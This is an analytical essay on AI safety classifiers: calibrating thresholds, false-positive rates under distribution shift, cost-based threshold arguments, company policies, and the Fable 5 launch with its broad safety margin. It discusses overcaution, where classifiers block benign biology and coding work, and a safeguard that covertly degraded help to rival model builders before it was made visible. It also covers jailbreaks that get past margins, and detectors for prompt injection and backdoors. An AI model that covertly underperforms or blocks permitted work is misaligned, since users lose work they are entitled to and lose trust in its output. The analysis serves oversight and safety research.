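The conformal thresholds met the target for all three models, and the ordinary ones met it only for BERT. Tied scores probably explain these large differences. The conformal correction is too small to explain them, since with 2,000 examples and a 1% target it moves the threshold by only one position in the ranking. Claude gave only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10, whereas BERT gave 1,176. When hundreds of emails share a score, a threshold has to flag all of them or none. For Claude, one available cut-off flagged 0.8% of legitimate emails and another flagged 4.0%. The conformal method counts ties against flagging, which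 led to the 0.8% cut-off.

Coarse scores reduce recall even more at a lower target. When Bista and colleagues tightened the target to 0.1%, BERT still caught 96.8% of the bad emails, but Claude caught only 4.0%. Finer scores help. Averaging three GPT-4o runs, with some randomness switched on, raised the number of distinct scores from 33 for a single such run to 105. At the 1% target, recall rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5%. Breaking ties at random raised GPT-4o's recall to 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on a random number. A safety classifier that breaks ties this way might block a request and later allow an identical one.

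Classifiers for chatbots can have a similar problem. Karne tested gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reasons through a written policy before giving a verdict. Its scores bunched so tightly near the maximum that the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate was within a hundred-millionth of 1. Between 17% and 25% of requests got a different verdict from one run to the next.

The email experiment also shows how much the false-positive rate can vary between calibration samples. With BERT and a 1% target, samples of 100 legitimate emails gave an average false-positive rate of 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. Many of those thresholds must have missed the target even though the average met it. The standard deviation fell to 0.3 points with 500 emails and 0.2 with 1,000, the minimum sample size Bista and colleagues recommend.

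### When new traffic differs from the calibration sample

The assumption that new traffic resembles old traffic is the weakest part of the procedure. Bista and colleagues show that the false-positive rate is at most a + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new benign traffic (the largest difference in any event's probability between the two).

This limit is loose when the target is low. Suppose 1% of a provider's benign traffic is now a new kind of request, perhaps because a biology company has signed up, and the rest is unchanged. Then ε is at most 1%, and the limit for a 0.1% target is 1.1%. The provider would reach that limit only if the classifier flagged nearly every request of the new kind, but a classifier that tends to flag technical biology might come close.

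A threshold that meets its target on one ordinary collection of chatbot conversations can miss it on another. Karne applied thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat to LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, after filtering both in the same way, and they flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the prompts. Thresholds that flagged 1% of LMSYS flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. The collections differed in language, for instance, with 46% of the WildChat prompts in English against 79% of the LMSYS prompts. Each rate describes one population of users, so none of them is the classifier's "real" false-positive rate.

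The rate can also be lower on a provider's own traffic. Two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues set to 0.1% on WildChat refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's traffic. A rate measured on public data may therefore be off by a factor of two or three in either direction, even when both samples consist of real conversations.

The errors can be far larger when the calibration sample is artificial. Xiao studied a classifier that flags an email assistant's reply if it closely resembles the emails the assistant has retrieved, since the resemblance may mean that a planted instruction is copying itself. The threshold rule allowed at most 3 alerts on 192 legitimate calibration replies and produced none. On 192 new legitimate replies by GPT-6 Luna, the threshold flagged 15 (7.8%). A threshold calibrated in the same way for GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 69 of 192 (35.9%).

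By the rule of three, no alerts in 192 replies implies a rate below about 1.6%. But the replies came from only 24 request templates, eight per template. If replies to the same template score alike, the sample is closer to 24 independent examples, and the upper limit is about 12%. Chance could then explain the 7.8%, but not the 35.9%. The new replies used different templates and different source formats, and Xiao could not tell which change was responsible. Half of the legitimate tasks asked the assistant to quote a text or reuse a template, which makes false alarms much more likely than in ordinary email.

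The calibrated threshold missed the false-positive target and also greatly reduced recall. At its default threshold, the classifier caught 11 of the 19 replies in which GPT-6 Luna passed on a planted instruction, and it flagged 70 of the 192 new legitimate replies. At the calibrated threshold, it caught 1 of the 19. Recall can't be measured for GPT-6.1 Sol because it never passed the instruction on.

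Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether small samples could explain failures of this kind. They set thresholds for five detectors, four of which read a model's internal signals, to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a tidy collection of written instructions. They then ran the detectors on real users' prompts, including those in ToxicChat and WildChat. On ToxicChat, one detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts, depending on the model it was protecting. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target. With a calibration sample of 200, chance alone can explain rates up to about 9%, and most combinations were above that. MTK also did better when calibrated on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts. The high rates were mainly due to the kind of prompts in the sample, so adding more Dolly prompts would not have fixed them.

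Benign conversations written by a language model can be an even worse basis for setting a threshold. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, set a threshold using 183 synthetic conversations about subjects such as cooking and travel. At that threshold, their detector flagged more than 90% of 2,000 real WildChat conversations. Length probably contributed, because most of the synthetic conversations had only two user turns and many of the real ones were longer. The detector scores a conversation by its highest-scoring part, so a longer conversation has more chances to cross the threshold.

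Traffic also changes over time, and a cautious threshold may not protect against that. *CyberCane* (2026) describes phishing filters calibrated on older email and applied to a dataset from 2025. Conventional filters with a 1% false-positive target flagged 20% to 23% of the newer legitimate mail. Even when the rule allowed no false positives on the calibration data, the best of these filters flagged 8.9% of the newer legitimate mail, with a recall of 97.4%. Under the same rule, the paper's proposed system flagged 1.2%, but its recall was only 77.3%.

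Most of these detectors are research prototypes with targets of 1% or 5%, so their failures are a poor guide to how far a commercial classifier would miss a target of 0.1%. The failures do show that tidy instructions, synthetic conversations and replies built from a few templates are unreliable calibration samples. A provider that calibrates on a broad sample of recent real traffic avoids the worst of these errors, but a deployer with unusual users may still see a rate very different from the target.

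### What recalibration costs

Repeating the procedure on benign requests from the new traffic usually brings the false-positive rate back to the target, but the threshold often has to rise, which lowers recall.

Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated MTK on ToxicChat prompts to target a 5% false-positive rate. For Llama 2, the false-positive rate on ToxicChat fell from 23.6% to 5.4%, and average recall over twelve kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. For Llama 3, the false-positive rate fell from 11.6% to 3.2% and recall from 93.3% to 74.2%. Recall had been higher at the old threshold because MTK flagged far more benign prompts than the target allowed. Karne found a similar loss when moving from WildChat to LMSYS prompts. When the false-positive rate was held at 1% on the new prompts, WildGuard missed 258 of 344 harmful requests, up from 177, and Qwen3Guard missed 330, up from 245.

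A small change in the threshold can greatly change recall, because attacks of the same kind often have similar scores. With MTK protecting Llama 2, recall for one kind of attack was 11.4% at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% at a rate of 7.6%. A provider that looked only at its target rate would not notice that a slightly higher rate would catch the whole group. Measuring recall at several thresholds near the target, separately for each kind of attack, is therefore worthwhile before choosing one.

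Recalibration is enough only if the scores separate harmful from benign items well in the new traffic. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Normal scores differed between tasks such as mathematics and summarising, but triggered inputs still scored differently from normal ones on average, so the paper recommends keeping the detector and resetting the threshold on representative traffic. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that recalibration failed for one detector of malicious instructions hidden in documents. The detector gave certain harmless documents such high scores that a 1% false-positive rate required a threshold of 1.0, the maximum. At that setting it missed 98.3% of one group of attacks and 99.3% of another.

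Moving a single threshold cannot lower the false-positive rate and raise recall at the same time, because it leaves the ranking of requests unchanged. Improving both requires changing the scores. The detector that Chen and colleagues built flags text that looks unlike familiar safe text, so it is especially prone to errors on new subjects. A threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe text flagged between 12% and 92% of two unfamiliar benign datasets, depending on the model. They used a labelled sample, 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the unfamiliar benign data, to rescale the scores separately for different clusters of text. The false-positive rate on unfamiliar benign text fell to at most 4.1%, and recall rose from 0–30% to 68–98%.

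A provider that recalibrates a threshold also needs one set of benign requests to choose it and another to test it. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports false-positive rates as high as 79% when thresholds set for a 5% target were applied to a new dataset. Resetting the thresholds on benign examples from the new dataset met the target in every configuration, but this was nearly guaranteed because the evaluation used the same examples. The paper therefore doesn't claim that the thresholds will meet the target on future traffic. A provider also has to collect new scores whenever it changes the classifier or the classifier's prompt.

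## Who decides what rate is acceptable, and by what argument

A provider can set a threshold to meet almost any target false-positive rate, and at present each provider chooses its own target. No maximum rate appears in the five documents where one would probably be found. Three are company policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The other two are the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms.

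| Document | Limit on missed harm | Limit on wrongful blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Classifiers must stay at least as robust as the company's first ones | None |
| OpenAI's framework | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | None |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025 version) | A governance body must judge the safeguards adequate before release | None |
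| EU code of practice | Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk | None |
| Digital Services Act | No maximum error rate, only a duty to report | No maximum error rate, only a duty to report |

### What the companies have committed to

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) mentions a "target false positive rate" for the release version of the classifiers that guard against weapons work, but Anthropic hasn't published the number. The target was lower than the one for an earlier system, which outsiders had tried to break in a public challenge. Anthropic warned that the released version might be less robust because of the lower target and its smaller classifiers.

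Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published the same month, calls false positives inevitable. The company expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic and promised to keep refining the classifiers, but it set no upper limit on the false-positive rate. Anthropic therefore broke no stated limit when it launched Fable 5 a year later with almost all biology queries blocked.

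In the current policy, version 3.4, Anthropic commits to keeping its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, but does not promise to keep wrongful blocking from getting worse. The policy's risk thresholds also leave out cyberattacks, which Anthropic covers in a separate compliance framework, according to its Transparency Hub. The classifiers that interrupt coding and debugging therefore probably fall outside the policy.

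Even for harm that classifiers miss, Anthropic has published an expectation but no firm limit. In 2025 it expected a publicly known jailbreak that could extract detailed answers across a whole weapons domain to be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. If such jailbreaks were available far more often, it would consider fixes with serious drawbacks.

OpenAI's framework requires an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, again without numbers. It lists precision and recall among the possible tests of a monitoring system. A minimum precision would limit false positives indirectly, but OpenAI describes the list as illustrative. The framework comes closest to limiting wrongful blocking where it says that the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, should keep any further safeguards it requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting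 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the wording may change.

Both companies have written further documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework that relates its practices to the EU code and to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The announcement's list of the framework's subjects includes cyber offence, security and incident response, but not wrongful blocking.

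### The European rules

The EU code of practice calls for companies to decide in advance how much systemic risk they will accept and to show that their safeguards withstand jailbreaks. It includes filtering inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard. A filter that blocked far too much could satisfy these requirements.

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires online services, apart from small firms, to report at least once a year on the automated tools they use for content moderation, including indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The act sets no maximum error rate.

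It is uncertain whether this duty applies to chatbots. The act covers services that transmit or store what their users provide, and it defines moderation as action on content from users. A prompt might fit that definition, but the model's answer fits it poorly. The act is more likely to cover a chatbot that searches the web, because it also covers search engines. It is least likely to cover a provider that only sells model access to other companies.

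### Who makes the decision

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether release plans can go ahead. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

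These procedures mainly assess whether safeguards are strong enough. Anthropic also requires its risk reports to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks. The policy doesn't require the company to count blocked work in that comparison, even though a model that refuses to help biologists has fewer benefits. Outside reviewers have to recommend ways to reduce risk further, but nobody has to ask them whether the classifiers block too much.

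### Weighing a block against a miss

The standard argument for choosing a threshold compares the costs of the two errors. It rests on three premises:

1. The provider must either block a request or allow it, and should choose the option with the lower expected cost.
2. Blocking a benign request costs C_fp, allowing a harmful one costs C_miss, and correct decisions cost nothing.
3. The classifier's score can be converted into P, the probability that the request is harmful.

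The expected cost of blocking is then (1 − P) × C_fp, and the expected cost of allowing is P × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

P × C_miss > (1 − P) × C_fp,

which rearranges to

P > C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss).

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false positive, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 999), or 0.1%. The provider should then block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful, including one that is 99.8% likely to be benign.

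This 0.1% is easy to confuse with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is a different quantity. The cutoff applies to a single request, while the false-positive rate depends on how many benign requests look suspicious enough to exceed it. Take an invented million requests, 100 of them harmful, which a classifier sorts into four bands:

| Chance that a request is harmful | Requests | Harmful | Benign |
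|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| 1% | 3,000 | 30 | 2,970 |
| 0.2% | 5,000 | 10 | 4,990 |
| 0.001% | 991,500 | about 10 | about 991,490 |

The acceptable false-positive rate now depends on how bad a miss is:

| Cost of a miss, in false positives | Cutoff | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 2% | 0.045% | 50% |
| 199 | 0.5% | 0.34% | 80% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.84% | 90% |
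| 999,999 | 0.0001% | 100% | 100% |

If one miss counts as much as 999 false positives, the provider should block the whole 0.2% band, where 499 of every 500 requests are benign. Blocking it adds 4,990 false positives but prevents 10 misses, which are equivalent to 9,990 false positives.

C_miss is the weak point because nobody knows its value. Anthropic declined to set a numerical robustness target for this reason, writing that the risk of AI-assisted weapons can't yet be quantified from real-world statistics. In this example, if estimates of C_miss differ by a factor of twenty, the false-positive rates the formula gives differ by about as much.

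The formula is more useful in reverse, to work out how a provider's choices weigh misses against false positives. A provider that blocks the 0.2% band is acting as if a miss is at least 499 times as bad as a false positive, and its managers can consider whether they agree.

The same reasoning applies to an update Anthropic tested. After it retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false-positive rate on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. If one in 10,000 requests at that level is an attack, the update prevents about 10 misses per million requests and adds about 36,000 false positives. It is then worthwhile only if a miss does at least 3,400 times as much harm as a false positive, which may well be true for a weapons classifier. Anthropic thought that training on more harmless advanced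 biology would probably reduce the extra false positives.

The other premises are also simplifications. For example, a provider can send a flagged request to a fallback model instead of blocking it. If this halves the harm of a false positive, a ratio of 999 between the harm of a miss and that of a false positive becomes 1,998, and the cutoff for flagging falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. A provider with a good fallback model therefore has a reason to flag more requests. Anthropic took this approach when it launched Fable 5, combining fallback with a wide safety margin.

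False positives also differ in how much harm they do. A novelist can rephrase a question, but an engineer who is blocked while repairing a hospital's network may lose hours during an attack. If blocking the engineer does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary false positive, and a miss still does 999 times as much, the cutoff rises from 0.1% to 100/1,099, or about 9%. A single cutoff for both users would be too strict for the engineer or too loose for the novelist.

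### Whether a large enough harm justifies blocking everything

The last row of the table above raises an objection. No request is certain to be harmless, so P is never zero. If C_miss is large enough, the cutoff falls below the P of every request, so the provider should block them all.

Plausible figures can produce an unworkable cutoff. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the harm is valued at $200 billion and a false positive costs $2 of somebody's time, the cutoff for blocking a request is a one in a hundred billion chance of harm. No classifier could show that even a request for a soup recipe is that safe. Assuming a larger harm lowers the cutoff further.

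The best reply is that C_miss should include only the harm that the block itself prevents. Let H be the size of the disaster and d the amount by which one block reduces its probability, given that the requester is malicious. Then

C_miss = H × d.

The value of d is small because one answer isn't enough to make a weapon. The attacker may find the same information elsewhere, and still has to obtain materials and carry out difficult work. If d is one in ten million, a $200 billion disaster adds $20,000 to the cost of a miss. The cutoff is then about 0.01%, which is strict but still allows the soup recipe.

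For some requests d is close to zero. Anthropic gives the example of the chemical formula of sarin, a nerve agent, which is commonly available. Its weapons safeguards aren't intended to withhold the formula, but they often do. On the cost argument, blocking that question needs some other justification, such as that allowing it would make the classifier easier to fool on related questions.

Researchers can study d by checking whether an answer is already in textbooks and by running trials of how much a model helps novices with laboratory work. Critics can object that d is as speculative as H, so the reply replaces one unknown number with two. They are partly right, but an estimate drawn from such evidence is a better basis for a threshold than an imagined worst case.

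A provider should also compare thresholds by their effect on whole projects rather than single requests, weighing how much a stricter threshold reduces the chance that a weapons project succeeds against how much legitimate work it blocks. Anthropic expects that someone building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Blocking any one answer seems to prevent little, but allowing all of them could provide the full recipe. Suppose the project takes 50 answers and the classifier blocks each request independently with a probability of only 10%. The chance of getting all 50 answers is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This calculation doesn't justify a lenient threshold, because attackers keep trying after a block and a jailbreak that works on one question often works on the next.

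Neither company accepts that a large enough harm justifies any amount of blocking. Anthropic rejects a reading of its policy that would require extremely restrictive measures whose burdens are out of proportion to their benefits. OpenAI's framework comes closer to an absolute rule, because it requires the company to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI still planned a broad release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company would restrict only the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. This fits the reply about prevented harm, since the restriction applies where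 it is likely to prevent the most harm.

### Driving users to weaker safeguards

Another argument for low false-positive rates is that high ones undermine safety. Wrongful blocks frustrate legitimate users, some of whom switch to models with weaker safeguards. The strict provider then protects a smaller share of the world's AI use and has less influence over how other companies behave. On this view, a provider that cares about safety should limit its false positives even if it gives no weight to users' convenience.

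The argument has a gap, because the people whom false positives drive away are benign by definition, and a biologist with an honest question does no harm by asking it elsewhere. Malicious users may also leave, but they leave because of correct blocks, so a lower false-positive rate won't bring them back.

The argument therefore works only if false positives cause harm indirectly. One way is that customers who leave take their money to less careful companies. Anthropic similarly warns that if careful companies pause development while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. False positives also block useful work, as when a security flaw stays open because the classifier stopped someone from fixing it. That harm occurs even if the user never switches models, and it belongs in C_fp.

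The policies give no figure for how many users leave because of wrongful blocks. Without one, the argument supports lowering the rate but doesn't establish what level is low enough.

If every provider loosens its safeguards because a competitor's are looser, all of them end up with weak ones. OpenAI's framework addresses part of this problem. It lets the company relax safeguards after another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. The company must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The framework doesn't include losing customers among the grounds for relaxing safeguards.

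### Limits for each affected group

A provider can meet an average limit while concentrating its errors on some groups. Anthropic's early classifiers, for example, blocked chemists' requests about nine times as often as ordinary traffic. Supporters of group limits hold that people who do legitimate work shouldn't bear most of the burden of keeping others safe merely because of their subject or language. On that view, a fair limit would have to hold for each affected group separately.

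Requiring equal false-positive rates across groups conflicts with the cost argument. In the example with four bands, a cutoff of 0.1% produced 8,410 false positives. If half of them came from virologists, who sent 10,000 of the million requests, the virologists' false-positive rate would be about 42%, against 0.4% for everyone else. The provider applied the same rule to every request, but the rates differ because virology questions more often resemble dangerous ones. To bring the virologists' rate down to 0.4%, the provider would need a much higher cutoff for virology, where a missed dangerous request might do the most damage.

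There are practical objections too. A provider often doesn't know a user's profession, and users belong to many groups at once. Small groups are also hard to measure. Confirming a false-positive rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 unflagged benign requests per group, so 50 groups would require at least 150,000 requests.

These objections are stronger against requiring equal false-positive rates for everybody than against setting a looser ceiling for each group, such as 5%. About 60 benign requests from a group, with none flagged, could confirm that its rate is below 5%. That ceiling would still have ruled out the virologists' 42% false-positive rate.

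A provider can also reduce the burden on a group by exempting people it has vetted. In the example, exempting most of the virologists would remove most of their false positives, and few additional attackers would get through if the vetting worked. But exemptions favour people who have the backing of an institution. In 2025 Anthropic offered exemptions to organisations it had an established relationship with, after checking their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules. A student or an independent researcher in the same field would still face the ordinary classifier.

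The Digital Services Act sets a modest precedent for measuring groups separately. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to publish the accuracy of their moderation tools for each official EU language.

### A common ceiling or disclosure

A ceiling on false-positive rates that applied to every provider would give deployers a number to plan around. It would also force providers to notice when tightening their classifiers produces more false positives, which current policies don't require.

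Still, a single acceptable rate is hard to defend. Wrongly blocking a medical question can do more harm than wrongly blocking a joke, and missing instructions for a nerve agent is far more dangerous than missing an insult. The cost formula therefore gives each category its own cutoff. Providers also calculate rates over different units, so one could meet a ceiling per request and exceed the same ceiling per session. And a provider that measures false positives against its own rule could lower its rate by broadening the rule, because flags on newly prohibited content would then count as correct.

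A fixed ceiling might also delay urgent fixes. If Anthropic had been subject to a 20% limit on false positives for graduate-level biology questions, it could not have deployed the update that cut attack success from 11% to 0.53% until it had corrected the new errors. A sensible rule would let providers exceed the ceiling until a set deadline.

Providers could instead publish their false-positive rates and let each deployer decide what it can tolerate, which avoids setting one number for everybody. A hospital could choose a model with few false positives on medical questions and ignore its rate on chemistry questions.

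Companies publish more about the harm they catch than about the work they wrongly block. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report includes several figures for harmful material, such as a 99.7% block rate on 10,000 disguised versions of harmful biology questions. Its only false-positive figures are for graduate-level biology questions, before and after retraining. Axios reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate activity. The refusal figures in Fortune's coverage (2026) are for inappropriate requests. In one cybersecurity evaluation, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A security firm can tell from these figures that Astra is stricter, but not how often it would block the firm's own work.

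Providers have a reason to withhold some details. An attacker could use the false-positive rate for one narrow laboratory technique to learn where prohibited content begins. Anthropic removed information from the public version of its safeguards report partly to avoid helping attackers. A rate for chemistry as a whole would reveal much less, but a chemistry company could still use it to estimate how many false positives to expect.

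Disclosing false-positive rates works only if the rates are comparable and somebody can act on them. To make them comparable, the provider has to state what it counted and which rule it used to decide that a request was benign. Large deployers can usually act on the rates by choosing a different model. A student whose school picked the tutoring app can't, so disclosure protects that student only if the school or the app's maker looks at the rates. This is a good reason to combine disclosure with a loose ceiling on the rate for each group.

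## Deliberate blocking of probably benign requests

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it knowingly blocked many requests it believed were harmless, and publicly explained why. Within three weeks it had replaced one safeguard because users objected, and tightened another after the US government intervened.

### How the safety margin works

Anthropic explains the safety margin by placing cybersecurity requests on a line from benign to ambiguous to harmful. Asking for a chain of software exploits is clearly harmful. Asking the model to look for vulnerabilities is ambiguous, because both defenders and attackers do it. The classifier blocks both kinds of request. The margin extends the block into the benign part of the line, to requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful, so only requests that look very clearly safe get an answer.

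The margin catches harmful requests that happen to look mild, and it also stops small jailbreaks. Suppose every undisguised harmful request scores above 0.8, and a jailbreak works by lowering the score. If the threshold is 0.8, a disguise that lowers scores by 0.05 gets some harmful requests through. If the threshold is 0.5, the same disguise unblocks only requests that would otherwise have scored between 0.5 and 0.55, and those are probably benign. An attacker would have to lower the score by at least 0.3 to get a harmful request through. In general, if h is the lowest score of an undisguised harmful request and t is the threshold, the margin stops any disguise that lowers scores by less than h − t. The tradeoff is that the provider also blocks every benign request that scores between t and h.

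A jailbreak that hides the content completely, so that the classifier scores it near zero, gets past a margin of any width. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. Minor ones unlock only requests in the margin or some ambiguous ones, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviours. As of 30 June, it believed that every jailbreak reported for Fable 5 was minor.

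In July, Anthropic replaced the three-part line with four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, other malware, evading antivirus software | block everything |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models miss | block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known legitimate users |
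| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing malware | allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Most of the margin is in the low-risk dual-use category, and some extends into the benign one. The boundary for finding vulnerabilities is especially hard to enforce because it depends on what other models can find. A request to search a codebase for flaws looks much the same whether the flaws are easy or hard to spot, and nobody knows which until the search is over. A classifier that reliably stops difficult searches will therefore stop many easy ones too.

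Anthropic illustrated the margin with a diagram that has no scale. It did not say in either post how many benign requests fall inside the margin or how many attacks the margin stops.

### The launch on 9 June

In the month before it released Fable 5 with its widest safety margin yet, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

In biology and chemistry, Anthropic went further and sent most requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. According to the launch announcement, Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because models had become better at real scientific work. It gave the example of a test on adeno-associated viruses, which are used to deliver gene therapies. The less restricted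 Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's shell better than specialised protein models did. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus.

A filter this broad caught very simple questions. On 10 June, "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, although the question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared.

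Anthropic's stated priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Classifiers that separate dangerous biology and security work from the rest more precisely would take longer to build.
2. Until they are ready, Anthropic can release the model with broad filters or keep it from the public.
3. A user whose request is flagged gets Opus 4.8, which is what that user would have had if Anthropic had waited.
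4. With broad filters, the risk of misuse is about as low as it would be without a release.

If all four are true, releasing early leaves nobody worse off than waiting, and it helps users in sessions with no fallback, which Anthropic said make up more than 95% of the total. The provider can also learn from real traffic where its classifiers go wrong. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly for that purpose.

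The third premise is roughly right. A biologist gained nothing from Fable 5 at launch but could carry on with Opus 4.8. The exception is a developer who built an agent on Fable 5 without arranging a fallback, and whose agent then stopped halfway through a job. The second premise leaves out the option of a somewhat narrower filter that might already have been good enough, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had one. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because a model that nobody can use can't be jailbroken. The US government disputed that premise three days later.

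### Making a hidden safeguard visible

Anthropic at first hid its safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models. The safeguard covered work such as building training infrastructure or designing AI chips. In the original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said it would make Fable 5 less effective, for instance by changing the prompt or steering the model's internal activations, rather than have it fall back to another model.

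Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, objected that Anthropic was misleading its users. He thought the measure was more about protecting the company's competitive position than about safety, and asked why Anthropic had not simply used a classifier to downgrade these requests, as it did for biology requests.

Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. In a changelog dated 11 June, Anthropic recorded that it had updated the safeguards' behaviour and their description throughout the system card.

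Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding a safeguard. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with "very few false positives". The company called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

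Visible failures can raise the false-positive rate because they let an attacker keep rewording a request until one version works. Suppose each reworded request has a 2% chance of getting past the classifier. The chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. To keep that chance at 2%, the provider has to cut the chance per attempt to about 0.04%, which with the same classifier means lowering the threshold and flagging more benign requests. An attacker who can't tell a weakened answer from an ordinary one doesn't know when to stop rewording. This protection is partial, because somebody building a model can often test whether the advice works.

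Anthropic's explanation implies that it accepted more false positives in exchange for visibility, though it did not say so outright or give a new rate.

Visible false positives can do less harm than hidden ones even if they are more frequent. A user who sees the fallback can rephrase the request or try another model, whereas a user who unknowingly receives bad advice may spend weeks building on it. Hidden safeguards also make people suspicious of ordinary mistakes, including people the safeguards never affect. If a hidden false positive does ten times as much harm as a visible one, Anthropic could visibly flag up to ten times as many benign requests before users were worse off overall. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert had already allowed for more false positives early on, and welcomed being able to test whether the restrictions affected a given piece of work.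 Lambert still worried about the concentration of power in a company that could impose such restrictions and keep its lead in the market.

### The export controls and the new classifier

The Amazon researchers' prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon took its concerns to senior officials on 11 June.

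Accounts differ on what happened next. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. In IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, a source familiar with Anthropic says the company had 90 minutes to withdraw it and had heard nothing before then about a threat to national security. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that Amodei refused. On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

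Anthropic responded that the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also noted that many users had complained that its safeguards were too broad. Sacks found it inconsistent for a company that stresses AI safety to say that a jailbreak of its own model wasn't serious.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique but also flags more routine coding. Anthropic did not say how much more. It reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

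Anthropic said the safety margin had worked as intended, because the technique elicited only a borderline behaviour that the classifiers block out of caution, and none of the model's more dangerous abilities. Anthropic still blocked the technique, even though doing so disrupted ordinary coding work.

A margin is useful as a buffer only if the provider can tolerate some jailbreaks that reach it. If the provider must fix every one, the margin becomes part of what it has to protect, and it needs another margin outside the first. Each new margin would push the threshold further into harmless work, even if no attacker ever obtained anything dangerous.

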